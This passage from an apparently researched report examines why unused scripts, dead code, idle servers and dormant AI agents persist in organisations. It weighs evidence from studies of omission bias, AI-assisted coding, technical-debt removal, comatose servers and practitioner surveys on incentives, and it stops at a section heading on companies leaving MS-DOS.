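Omission bias could stop a sole owner from retiring a script that is costing them money. In the previous section's worked example, a sole owner would gain $28,000 from retirement before allowing for a 5% chance of a $100,000 loss. Suppose a loss the owner causes by acting feels k times as bad to them as the same loss from inaction. They would keep the script only if k were above 5.6, which would be a very strong bias. If the chance of a loss were 20%, an unbiased owner would still gain from retiring the script, but an owner with a k just over 1.4 would keep it. Omission bias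 should therefore matter most for removals that are risky and only moderately worthwhile.

The bias also matters when other people have it. In *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), Baron and Ritov asked people to evaluate choices whose outcomes they knew. Participants always judged an action that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that led to it. Colleagues who think this way will blame an engineer more for delaying the accounts by switching off a script than for leaving on a script that does equal damage by matching payments to the wrong invoices. An engineer who expects that reaction has a real incentive to leave the script alone, even if they don't share the bias.

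The difference between actions and omissions shrank or reversed for the better outcome, so people may be quite willing to praise a removal that goes well. But a successful retirement, like the prevented failures in Repenning and Sterman's article, leaves little for them to notice and praise. The judgements support the idea that someone who removes automation has reason to fear blame, but they were about hypothetical cases and don't show how much managers actually punish people for outages.

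### Extending code that AI helped to write

Taking over an automation also means taking over its code. If AI helps people write code faster but makes that code harder to change, it shifts work from the builder to the next maintainer, and the builder does a smaller share of the upkeep. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

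In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Some used AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the others worked without AI. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Forty worked on code from the AI group and 35 on code from the other group. The researchers measured how long the work took, how much of the finished code the tests covered, how productive the developers felt, and the code's score on CodeHealth, an automated measure that deducts points for patterns that make code hard to follow.

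| Second-phase result | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | Cliff's δ = −0.079 | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | Cohen's d = 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | Cliff's δ = 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | Cohen's d = −0.21 | 0.37 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Cliff's δ runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to have higher values. None of the four differences was statistically significant, and two slightly favoured the AI-assisted code. This is evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code burdens the developers who take it over. It deserves more weight than anecdotes about messy AI code because the developers who extended the code were randomly assigned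 it.

The study is stronger evidence against a large burden than against a small or moderate one. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 developers in the second phase. With 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 57% chance of detecting one of 0.5 and 17% for one of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time ran from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. A delay of 38 minutes would be about 22% of the other group's median, so a moderate burden is still possible, as is a benefit. In a separate Bayesian analysis, code that habitual AI users had written with AI ended up scoring 0.10 points higher on CodeHealth (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19).

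Developers received code by lottery, but whether that code had been written with AI wasn't random. The first-phase developers who used AI liked working that way, and they included more Java beginners than the comparison group. Without AI, they might have written worse code than that group, so the raw comparison could understate AI's benefit. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, the results would leave out their lost time, though many first-phase volunteers never even started.

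More important for the incentive argument, the first-phase developers in both groups handed their code to a stranger and never had to extend it. The experiment varied the tool but held the builder's share of later work at about zero, so it provides little evidence about how people would write code they expected to maintain themselves. One second-phase participant, working without AI, reorganised part of the code to make it easier to think about and left the rest in the old style. "This will undoubtedly create problems for whoever comes next," the participant wrote.

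AI could also increase the maintenance work that falls on others without making any single program harder to maintain. The AI users in the first phase finished in 30.7% less time at the median. When scripts take less time to write, more of them are worth their builders' time. If a department then writes 130 scripts instead of 100, and each needs the same upkeep as before, total upkeep rises by 30%.

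Individual programs may also grow. AI users in the first phase added an average of 643 lines, compared with 216 for the others, but a few people account for the gap. The median AI user added fewer lines than the median non-user (123 compared with 166). One developer who pushed the AI to its limits added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. Borg and colleagues warn that such bloat could make whole systems harder to maintain even if each file is easy to read. They also cite He and colleagues, who compared 806 software projects before and after they adopted Cursor with projects that hadn't adopted it. Development sped up, but the code became more complex and automated checkers raised more warnings. That result is less reassuring than the experiment's, and it concerns whole projects rather than one feature in a small application.

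### What the builder learns

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the person who writes the code. They asked 52 developers, most of them professionals or freelancers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone could search the web. Afterwards, they all took a quiz about the library without AI.

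The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but all 26 members finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, while four people in the other group didn't. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them on their own. This may be why they learned more, though the experiment didn't vary the number of errors.

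Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and pasted in the result. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have scored well however they used the assistant.

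InfoQ (2026) reports an objection from the writer Tom Smykowski that the trial measures how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, and this limits what the trial can show about experienced staff working with familiar tools. But people who build small automations are often doing something new. A finance analyst writing a first script to read a bank's file is in much the same position as these developers were with Trio.

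The two trials' results are compatible, because a program can be easy to extend even if its author barely understands it. Someone adding a feature benefits from conventional structure, clear names and working tests, all of which an AI model can supply. The author's understanding, which Naur called the program's theory, may never get into the code. In both groups of the Java experiment, the second developer had to work from the code, so the experiment could show whether AI had made the code worse, but not what a company loses when an author who still works there can't answer questions about it.

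The tasks also differed, since the second-phase Java developers added a feature, whereas the largest gap on the Trio quiz was in finding faults. An unowned script usually needs attention because something has gone wrong, as the invoice script did when the bank changed its file format. An analyst who had pasted in the whole script might be no better at finding that fault than a colleague who had never seen it. The script would then in effect be unowned from its first day, even though its author still worked there.

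Borg and colleagues warn about this kind of loss, which they call "cognitive debt", although they found no sign that AI added debt to the code itself. Evidence from outside the laboratory is still indirect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in practice style between cohorts of learners that are consistent with AI use, but its tests can't establish that AI caused them.

Both trials used tools that are now old. The Java developers worked with the assistants of late 2024, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less from the user. On the other hand, both trials took AI away for the second stage. A real successor could ask a model to explain the code, and several of the Java developers who used AI in the first phase said it had helped them navigate an unfamiliar system.

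### Short tasks and long neglect

The Trio experiment took about an hour, and the typical Java extension took two or three hours. That is too short for the code's author to change jobs, for a credit control department to build a spreadsheet on top of the result, or for people to forget why one customer's payments need special treatment. The participants also knew exactly which code to work on, whereas a company has to find an unowned script before deciding what to do with it. Borg and colleagues say that the long-term effects need studies that follow real systems over time.

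An experiment could test the incentive explanation more directly without lasting for years. Researchers could tell a random half of the programmers that they will have to extend their own code in six months, and tell the other half that a stranger will do it. If the explanation is right, the second half should write fewer tests and notes.

Laboratory results can also exaggerate how long a bias would keep something running. In the Lego task, 41% of people removed the block without a reminder. If someone new looked at a useless script once a year and had the same 41% chance of thinking to remove it, only about 7% of such scripts would be left after five years. This calculation treats each year as a fresh chance, but the same overworked person may overlook the same script every time. Still, if many useless scripts last for five years or more, people briefly failing to think of removal can't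 be the whole explanation. Either hardly anyone is looking at the scripts, or the people who do look have a reason to leave them alone.

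## What records of code, servers and AI agents show

Version histories and server logs cover years, so they can show what happens to software long after its builder has moved on. A count of what remains explains little, because useful automation lasts too, and all the explanations considered so far predict that some useless automation will also last. Records are more helpful when they also show who removed something, or what people did after one circumstance changed.

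### Code that nothing uses

Dead code is code that remains in a program although nothing uses it. It differs from Naur's dead programs, which may still run but which nobody understands. Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Dead Code*, quote several measurements. Eder and colleagues (2012) studied a system of 25,390 methods, the small named blocks that make up a program, and found that 25% never ran during the study period. Caivano and colleagues (2021) traced dead methods through the histories of open-source desktop applications written in Java. Most had been dead since they were written. Dead methods generally survived many rounds of changes, and developers rarely put them back into use.

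Developers rarely revive dead code, so the chance of needing it again is a weak reason to keep it, especially since they could usually recover a deleted method from the version history. Unlike the invoice script, which was useful for years, some of the methods were dead from the start. The developers who wrote them were still around at that point, so departures can't explain how the dead code got there, though they may explain why it stayed.

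Dead code needs little upkeep, however, so its persistence is weak evidence that anyone's incentives are wrong. Because it never runs, it can't make errors such as matching a payment to the wrong invoice. Bugayenko cites one experiment in which removing dead methods improved the code's structure and shortened compile time, and another in which removing dead JavaScript noticeably changed the number of network requests only in laboratory test cases. If upkeep is close to zero, an organisation may lose less by leaving a dead method alone than by paying someone to check that nothing depends on it. Tools can greatly reduce the work of checking, and Meta has deleted millions of lines of dead code.

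### Shortcuts that programmers admit to

Programmers often mark their own shortcuts with comments such as "TODO" or "fixme". Researchers call these shortcuts self-admitted technical debt, and can search a project's history to see when each comment appeared, when it disappeared and who deleted it. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) did this for five open-source projects. Developers removed most of the admitted debt, and the person who removed it was usually the one who had introduced it. The median time to removal ranged from about 18 days in one project to 172 in another. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) puts the average share removed at 74.4%.

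The removal rate could be much lower when authors leave. If authors did more than half of the removals, everyone else removed less than 37% of the admitted debt. If every author had left the day after writing the comment, and their colleagues had removed no more than they actually did, at least 63% of the debt would have stayed in the code, instead of 26%. This is a worst case, because colleagues might have removed more if the authors had been gone.

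Developers told Maldonado and colleagues that they mostly removed admitted technical debt while fixing bugs or adding features. They might therefore have little occasion to remove it from a script that nobody is changing.

Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou (2022), in *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?*, studied how quickly developers fix problems that other people introduced. They ran an automated code checker over more than 44,000 changes to 36 open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Developers fixed about half of the problems it found, and the person who had introduced the problem made about half of those fixes. That share was roughly two-thirds in the Python projects and one-third in the Java projects, which had many more developers. People weren't significantly faster at fixing problems they had introduced themselves. For the simplest kind of code problem, for example,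 73% of the fixes by the person who introduced it and 71% of the fixes by others came within a week.

So other developers can be just as quick with this sort of repair. But the comparison covers only problems that somebody eventually fixed, and the incentive explanation is mainly about problems that nobody fixes. A developer who fixed someone else's code may also have been able to ask the author about it. Tan and colleagues left out problems that disappeared when somebody deleted the whole file, so their data can't show whether authors or other developers are more likely to retire code.

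Faults in a system's overall design may be harder to hand over. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026) traced 896 such faults in ten large Apache projects, all of which were eventually repaired. Among the faults repaired by someone other than the person who introduced them, those in files that many developers had been changing tended to last longer. This could be because shared responsibility weakens each person's reason to act, or because the busiest files are the hardest to repair.

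Later studies of admitted debt have found much lower removal rates. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) left out methods less than two years old, to give developers time to deal with the debts, and still found that about 61% were never removed. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026), developers removed only 37.8% of the debts, after an average of about 690 days.

The definition of removal accounts for some of the difference. According to *Evidence is All We Need*, earlier researchers counted a debt as removed if they could no longer find the method that contained it. *Was self-admitted technical debt removal a real removal?* found that, in five Java projects, between 20% and 50% of the comments admitting debt had disappeared by accident, when someone deleted an entire method or class without repairing the shortcut. For upkeep, though, deleting the whole method is as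 good as a repair, and often better.

Programmers also record technical debt in issue trackers, a project's shared lists of work. *Beyond the Code* (Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) examined 286 debt issues that developers had closed in five projects. The median debt issue stayed open for 16.7 days, compared with 4.0 days for all issues. The repairs were no bigger (18 changed lines compared with 20), so the amount of code to change doesn't explain the delay. Developers may have put off fixing debt because they got little credit for it, or because they rightly judged that bugs affecting users were more urgent. Of the 167 debt issues that could be linked to a specific proposed change, only 29% also had a comment in the code, so studies that rely on comments miss a lot of openly acknowledged debt.

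### When the main developers leave

None of those studies compares code whose author has left with code whose author is still there. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) come closer in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* by looking at whole projects. They identified the main developers of each of 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, defined as the smallest group whose members were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person. They counted a developer as gone if the developer's last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change.

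In 315 of the projects (16%), all the main developers had left. New main developers took over 128 of these (41%), usually one person per project, and about two-thirds of the takeovers happened within a year. Minor contributors still made some changes to the other 187 projects, but the median was 126 changes after the departure, compared with 505 in the projects that were taken over.

Avelino and colleagues asked the rescuers why they had taken over, and 33 replied. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. This fits Olson's account, in which one member of a group may provide a shared good alone when their own benefit outweighs all the money and effort it takes. It also suggests that useful software is more likely to find a new owner than useless software, because its users would lose something if it were abandoned. The rescuers' most common difficulty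 was a lack of time, followed by trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code. In the second case, someone was ready to understand the project and take responsibility for it, but the person who could give them authority had gone.

The 41% is probably too high for ordinary software. Avelino and colleagues chose the most popular projects in six programming languages and excluded any labelled as unmaintained. They also counted a departure only if someone else changed the project at least a year later, so they missed projects where all work stopped when the main developers left. The analyst's invoice script had only a handful of users, few of whom could program. But a company can order an employee to take over a script, while an open-source project has to wait for a volunteer.

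Developers often leave projects. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more.

### Code written with AI

If authors do much of the cleaning up, it matters what happens to code that an AI tool wrote and a person merely accepted. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the study of Cursor that Borg and colleagues cited, matched projects that adopted the tool with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. It measured how much each group changed over time, so that a trend affecting both wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

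Projects added roughly three to five times as much code in the first month after adopting Cursor, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated checker rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. A second statistical model, which adjusted for how fast each project was growing, showed no separate effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. The extra warnings therefore seem to have come mostly from having more code rather than worse code.

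Complexity then slowed later work. The model in the paper by He and colleagues implies that doubling a project's complexity would reduce the code it added the following month by about 39%. The paper gives the reduction as 64.5%, but that is the increase in added code that the model's coefficient implies for halving complexity.

If builders were passing upkeep to other people, we would expect a brief gain followed by lasting problems, as happened here. However, half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three contributors or fewer, so in many of them the same people must have experienced both the fast first month and the slower months afterwards. They may have misjudged the tool, or thought the early speed was worth the later slowdown. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and today's tools are much more capable.

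In a larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,600 code changes that listed an AI assistant as an author, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each change, then looked for the same faults in the latest version. Of the 464,900 faults they could track, 22.7% were still there. For minor maintainability problems, the AI changes fixed slightly more than they introduced, but they introduced about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

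The share of faults that survived hardly varied with age, from 21.3% of those less than three months old to 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers kept finding and fixing faults at a steady rate, far fewer of the older ones should have survived. The figures suggest that developers fix most faults early and seldom return to the rest, much as in the Apache projects, where most repairs of simple problems came within a week. This reading is tentative because the older and newer faults come from different projects and versions of the tools. Liu and colleagues also have no matching figures for human-written code, so the 22.7% can't show that faults in AI-written code last unusually long.

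*Will It Survive?* (2026) compares code from AI agents with human code, though it tracks lines of code rather than faults. It tests the fear that agents' code is "disposable", meaning that developers accept it quickly and soon have to rewrite or delete it. Across 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects, developers didn't change the agents' lines any sooner than human ones. When each accepted contribution was given equal weight, the agents' lines changed at a rate about 17% lower (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). The result depended on the agent, the date and the method of calculation. A follow-up by the same team, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), examines how measurement choices determine the result.

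Even a firm finding about how long code lasts would be ambiguous, since lines can survive because they work well or because nobody understands them well enough to change them. In *Will It Survive?*, the size of a file and how recently people had changed it predicted further changes to an agent's code better than the content of the code did. Code in rarely edited files tends to stay unchanged, regardless of its quality.

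### Idle servers

Unused machines cost more to keep than unused code, because somebody has to buy them and pay for the electricity. Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, measured how many servers in company data centres were doing nothing in 2014 and 2015. They called a server comatose if it had shown no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months. Their data came from TSO Logic, whose software finds such servers. Koomey and Taylor also counted virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers and share a physical server. Koomey puts the number of virtual machines at 32,000 in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*.

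| What Koomey and Taylor measured | Year | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers at the original five facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| Physical servers at four of those five | 2014 | 34% |
| Physical servers at the same four | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers at seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Virtual machines | 2015 | 30% |

These percentages are old and may be a poor guide to how many servers are idle today. But the comatose share fell from 34% to 8% after managers at the four facilities saw how many of their servers were comatose, and the facilities got rid of most of those servers within a year. If the main obstacle were that one department would pay for removal while others got the saving, a list of idle servers should have made little difference. Ignorance therefore looks like a better explanation than incentives for why these servers had been kept.

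But the comparison doesn't clearly separate the two explanations. Koomey and Taylor attribute the fall to managers realising how much money they were wasting. If a data centre's manager paid for all the servers from one budget, they would also have kept the saving, so the incentive explanation would predict removal as soon as the manager knew. Twenty departments sharing the cost of a script might respond differently to the same list. There was also no comparison group, and the fifth facility didn't release its figures for 2015. Some of the other four added servers, which lowers the percentage even if none are removed, but their total would have had to more than quadruple to account for the whole fall.

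*The Case of the Zombie Servers*, an article by the US environmental group NRDC, reports that the researchers' recommendations covered management practices, information flows and incentives. The before-and-after figures relate mostly to information.

The definition of comatose also leaves out a lot of useless work. A server whose only job was to run the redundant invoice script every Monday would have shown occasional activity, so Koomey and Taylor would have classed it as idle. They could have put a server that ran an essential monthly report in the same class. Activity logs are useful for finding dormant machines, but they can't show whether anyone needs a working machine's output.

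### Dormant AI agents

In October 2026, Pogorelec reported a newer count of the same kind from Arrakis Security, and it has the same limitation. Of all enabled agents, 76% had been idle for at least 60 days and 44% for at least 180. Quarterly schedules therefore can't account for most of the dormancy, since more than half of the agents idle for 60 days had also been idle for 180.

Nineteen percent of the agents used passwords or similar keys that never expired and were written into their settings. These agents keep their access after their work stops unless somebody revokes it. Seventy percent of all the agents were connected to at least one service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage.

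Arrakis sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise neglect. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, told Pogorelec that nobody removes unused agents "because in most companies nobody owns it". He may be right, but the dormancy figures don't show it, because they are based only on when each agent last ran. They may include agents with attentive owners, and they would leave out an agent that still runs every hour but has had no owner since its builder resigned.

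Counting only the agents that are still enabled can also understate how often people retire them. Suppose a company creates 100 agents a month, deletes 90 of them a month later and forgets the other ten. After two years it has 240 forgotten agents and 90 new ones awaiting deletion. Forgotten agents would make up 73% of those counted in a survey that day, even though the company deletes nine out of every ten it creates. Another company might create 14 agents a month, never delete any, and have about the same total after two years, with a similar share idle. To tell the two companies apart, Arrakis would need to record how many agents its customers create and delete each month, and whether each agent still has an owner.

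## What practitioners say they are rewarded for

Version histories and activity logs don't record why someone left a shortcut or an old script alone, but researchers can ask in surveys and interviews. People may give self-flattering or mistaken answers, but even a mistaken answer about rewards is useful because people act on the rewards they expect.

### Plenty of encouragement, few rewards

Besker, Martini and Bosch (2021), in *The use of incentives to promote Technical Debt management*, tested the incentive claim more directly than anyone else. They surveyed 258 software professionals, nearly all from seven Scandinavian companies, about how their employers treated people who kept technical debt down. Respondents answered on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then interviewed 32 of the respondents in groups.

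| What the respondent's employer did | Agreed at least somewhat | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded them or their team for keeping debt down | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Penalised them for not keeping it down | 17.5% | 6.5% |
| Forced them to keep it down | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| Encouraged them to keep it down | 60.3% | 33.7% |

Only two people strongly agreed that they were rewarded, while 100 strongly disagreed. All seven companies had an explicit goal of reducing their debt, so rewards may be even rarer elsewhere. None of the seven had a reward scheme for any kind of behaviour, and no interviewee knew of a fine or pay cut over debt. The few who reported rewards or penalties may have been thinking of praise and blame. One interviewee said a better reputation would be reward enough.

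The incentive explanation assumes that people gain little from cleaning up, and these answers suggest that they do. They don't show that the lack of rewards causes the debt, because there was no comparison group of companies with reward schemes. Besker and colleagues also conclude that encouragement can significantly reduce debt, but they base this on what the interviewees believed. Neither of their surveys measured how much debt anyone had.

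Besker and colleagues cite earlier work in which software companies typically gave bonuses to managers whose projects made a high profit or stayed within budget. A manager on such a scheme has a reason to skip documentation that will save money only after the project ends. Rebouças de Almeida, Treude and Kulesza (2021) asked 71 experienced practitioners how business contributes to technical debt and, from their answers, linked it to tight deadlines and to putting features ahead of quality.

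### What managers think they encourage

Besker and colleagues ran a second survey at one company with about 385,000 employees, which already had an initiative on technical debt. They asked 26 managers what they encouraged their teams to do, and 46 technical staff what their managers encouraged them to do.

| Encouragement from managers to | Managers who said they gave it | Technical staff who said they got it |
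|---|---|---|
| Avoid and remove debt | 91% | 46% |
| Report debt in the official list of work | 86% | 56% |
| Take on debt deliberately when it brings a benefit | 67% | 56% |

Managers most often said they encouraged staff to avoid and remove debt, but this was the kind of encouragement staff were least likely to have noticed. More staff felt encouraged to take on debt than to remove it, although the difference is only about four people. Colleagues seem to have mattered more than managers, since 79% of staff said their teammates encouraged them to avoid or remove debt.

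The percentages are consistent with answers from 21 managers and 43 staff, so a few participants probably skipped these questions. The gap between 91% and 46% is still too large to attribute to chance. But the participants worked at several sites in different countries, and the staff may not have been describing the managers who replied. Managers who care about debt may also have been more willing to answer questions about it. Over three-quarters of the technical staff were architects, who design systems, and only about six were developers.

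In follow-up interviews, both groups said teams were encouraged to fix small debts that were about to get in the way of new features. Some managers set aside 10–20% of their teams' time for this. Large repairs needed a budget and usually lost out to features. Managers and staff could therefore both be honest when they disagreed about whether managers encouraged removal, because the staff were thinking of the large repairs. Teams also tended to lose the time set aside for small fixes when features took longer than planned, much as in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap.

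Most of the staff (63%) said that managers encouraged them to remove debt if they could provide a business case, but only 21% said they could do it whenever they wanted. Asking for a business case is sensible before a large repair, but for a small one, writing the case can take as long as the work. In the earlier invented example, documenting and testing the invoice script would take 24 hours and save two hours a month, so recovering the time would take a year. If the business case took another 24 hours to write, recovering the time would take two years. The person writing it would also have to know how much time other departments were losing.

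One interviewee in the first round said that engineers "really want to do it" but that "we don't have the funding". These engineers cared about cleaning up but lacked paid time for it, which doesn't fit a simple version of the incentive claim, in which the people who could clean up don't care enough to do it. If there is a misplaced incentive, it lies with whoever sets the budget and gets more credit for a new feature than for a repair.

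### Rewards people can game and rules they can't ignore

Some interviewees thought rewards would help, at least by showing that the company took technical debt seriously. Others objected that removing debt should be a normal part of the job. A more practical objection was that developers could easily cheat by introducing a large debt and then collecting the reward for removing it. A developer who fixed a problem at once would get nothing, because there would be no recorded debt to remove, so it would be better for them to wait until a manager had noticed the problem.

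A bonus for each retired script would have the same fault, since it would reward people for writing scripts that soon needed retiring. A company could stop people from collecting bonuses on their own scripts by paying only for scripts that somebody else wrote, but two colleagues could still retire each other's.

Interviewees disliked penalties more than rewards. One predicted that people would "sweep it under the carpet" and deny knowing about any debt. Unowned automation is especially easy to hide, so a company that fined departments for unregistered bots might hear about fewer of them. Penalties can also fall on the wrong person, such as a developer whose project manager ordered a shortcut to meet a deadline.

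Enforced rules had more support where several teams shared the same code. One interviewee's company had only recommendations for dealing with debt, which each team applied in its own way. The interviewee said that with shared ownership everyone needs common rules, and that these "need to be forced by someone". An interviewee at another company, where managers had become stricter about other development rules, remembered when pride in the product had been enough: "It was your baby". That interviewee attributed the change to the organisation's scale. Both accounts fit Olson's argument about group size.

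All seven companies enforced some rules about coding standards, documentation and tests, though none about technical debt itself. Developers had to meet these rules before they could deliver their work, so they did part of the upkeep in advance. Rules like these wouldn't have applied to the invoice script, because an analyst in a finance department doesn't deliver software through the IT department's checks.

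### Why known debts stay unpaid

The InsighTD project, which ran matching surveys in several countries, asked practitioners to describe an example of technical debt that had significantly affected a project, and to say whether anyone had removed it, and how or why not. Ramač and colleagues, whose figures on the causes of debt come from the same project, also found that missing or inadequate tests and documentation made up about 29% of the examples.

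Freire, Torres and colleagues, in *Surveying Software Practitioners on Technical Debt Payment Practices*, analysed 432 replies from Brazil, Chile, Colombia and the United States. In 60% of cases the debt was still unpaid. That isn't the rate for technical debt in general, because the survey asked for examples that had caused trouble. The five most common explanations, as shares of all the reasons given, were:

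- low priority (19.7%)
- lack of organisational interest (16.2%)
- a focus on short-term goals (15.3%)
- cost (12.2%)
- lack of time (7.9%).

The incentive explanation would predict a focus on short-term goals, at least if the people setting the goals expect to have moved on before the long-term consequences arrive. "Low priority" could mean that nobody gets credit for the repair, or that the repair isn't worth doing. The second reading supports the rival view that old software often persists because leaving it alone is the right decision. The survey can't distinguish between these readings because it had no questions about who would pay for the repair and who would benefit.

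The answers give less support to two other explanations. Fear of breaking something isn't among the ten most common reasons; the closest is the complexity of the debt, at 2.2%. Discontinued projects also made up only 2.2% of the reasons, so few of these debts disappeared because the product failed, as Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari describe. The survey can't test whether ignorance keeps debt in place, because people can only describe debts they know about.

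Freire and colleagues also sorted the reasons into decisions not to remove technical debt (59%) and impediments that stopped a team that wanted to remove it (41%). Decisions made up 59% of the reasons given by both technical staff and managers (p = 0.97), although the researchers had suspected that technical staff would mostly cite impediments and managers mostly decisions. This similarity makes it less likely that developers were simply blaming their bosses. But the researchers counted cost and lack of time as impediments, and somebody usually decides how much money and time a team gets. If those two reasons count as decisions, the share of decisions rises to about 79%.

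More than a quarter of the practices mentioned by teams that had fixed technical debt were ways to get more time or resources for the work, such as a later deadline or a bigger budget. This fits the complaint about funding in Besker and colleagues' interviews.

A larger analysis by Freire, Rios and colleagues (2023) covered 653 replies from six countries and again found that most debts were unpaid, mainly because of planning and management, but it draws on the same project and so isn't independent confirmation. DX's newsletter summary of the analysis, *Developers' Perspectives on Technical Debt Payment*, lists the leading reasons as lack of time, cost and lack of organisational interest. It also quotes Atlassian's chief technology officer as saying that development leads there "didn't feel they had permission" to spend time fixing their teams' problems.

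### What makes managers want to replace a system

Repairing a shortcut usually leaves the system running. Retiring a whole system is a bigger step, and risk matters more to the managers who decide whether to do it. Furneaux and Wade (2017), in *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, surveyed 112 senior managers of information systems and found that those who saw more risk in replacing a system were less inclined to replace it. They tended to see more risk when the system was complex or when their organisation had invested heavily in it.

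Complexity is a good reason for caution, because a complex system can break in more ways. Past investment is a weaker reason, since the money is gone whether or not the system stays. But it may be a sign of something that does matter, such as years of adjustments that other departments now depend on. The result also doesn't show whether the managers feared a loss to the company or blame for themselves, so it fits both the risk and incentive explanations.

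In *Determinants of packaged software discontinuance intentions*, Formby and a co-author extended their 2011 framework and tested it on managers at 103 South African organisations. The managers were most inclined to drop software that performed badly, didn't suit the organisation's needs or had few links to its other systems and work. This suggests that software tends to stay when it is useful or entangled with other systems and work. The study also considered whether the system's original sponsor was still there, but this wasn't among the strongest predictors.

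Neither survey applies well to a case like the invoice script, because the managers were answering about systems they had the authority to replace, and an unowned script may have no such manager. Both surveys also measured what managers intended to do, which may differ from what their organisations did. In *Unpacking the Process of IS Discontinuance*, Mehrizi and colleagues (2019) examined how organisations actually discontinue old systems.

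### Who has a process for retiring AI agents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. It announced that 82% of organisations "have unknown AI agents" in their systems, but the survey measured past discoveries: 82% said they had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Security teams therefore knew about these agents once they had discovered them, and a department head may have approved some of them earlier without telling the security team.

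Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. A sponsor can influence a survey through its choice of questions, and this one benefits when unknown agents look common and dangerous. The respondents work in security or IT, so they are better placed to report whether a formal process exists than to explain why a sales department forgot its agent. If people worried about AI agents were more likely to take part, the 82% figure is too high for organisations in general.

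In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of respondents reviewed agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented what agents were for, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them and just 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. Because the same people gave these answers, comparing them is somewhat safer than relying on any single percentage. Unusually worried respondents might shift all of the figures, but they wouldn't obviously produce such a large gap between looking after agents and retiring them. The dormant agents in Arrakis Security's records are consistent with that gap, though those records also come from a company that sells a remedy.

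Confidence was a poor guide to what organisations knew. Of the respondents, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents and 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, so at least half must fall into both groups. Some may have been confident because they had just found the missing agents.

The gap could mean that nobody gets credit for retiring an agent. It could also mean that agents were so new in January 2026 that many organisations hadn't yet needed to retire one, much as the General Services Administration started its bot programme without a plan for decommissioning. If newness is the reason, organisations that have used agents longer should be much more likely to have a retirement process. Experience should make less difference if the reason is incentives, unless retiring agents becomes somebody's job.

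## Companies that tried to retire a system, and what auditors found

Researchers who follow a system's retirement from start to finish, and auditors who read an agency's files afterwards, can see who did the work, who resisted it and which tasks nobody did. They usually choose their cases for a reason, often because something went wrong, so the cases are better evidence of how retirements get stuck than of how often they do.

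### Four software companies leave MS-DOS

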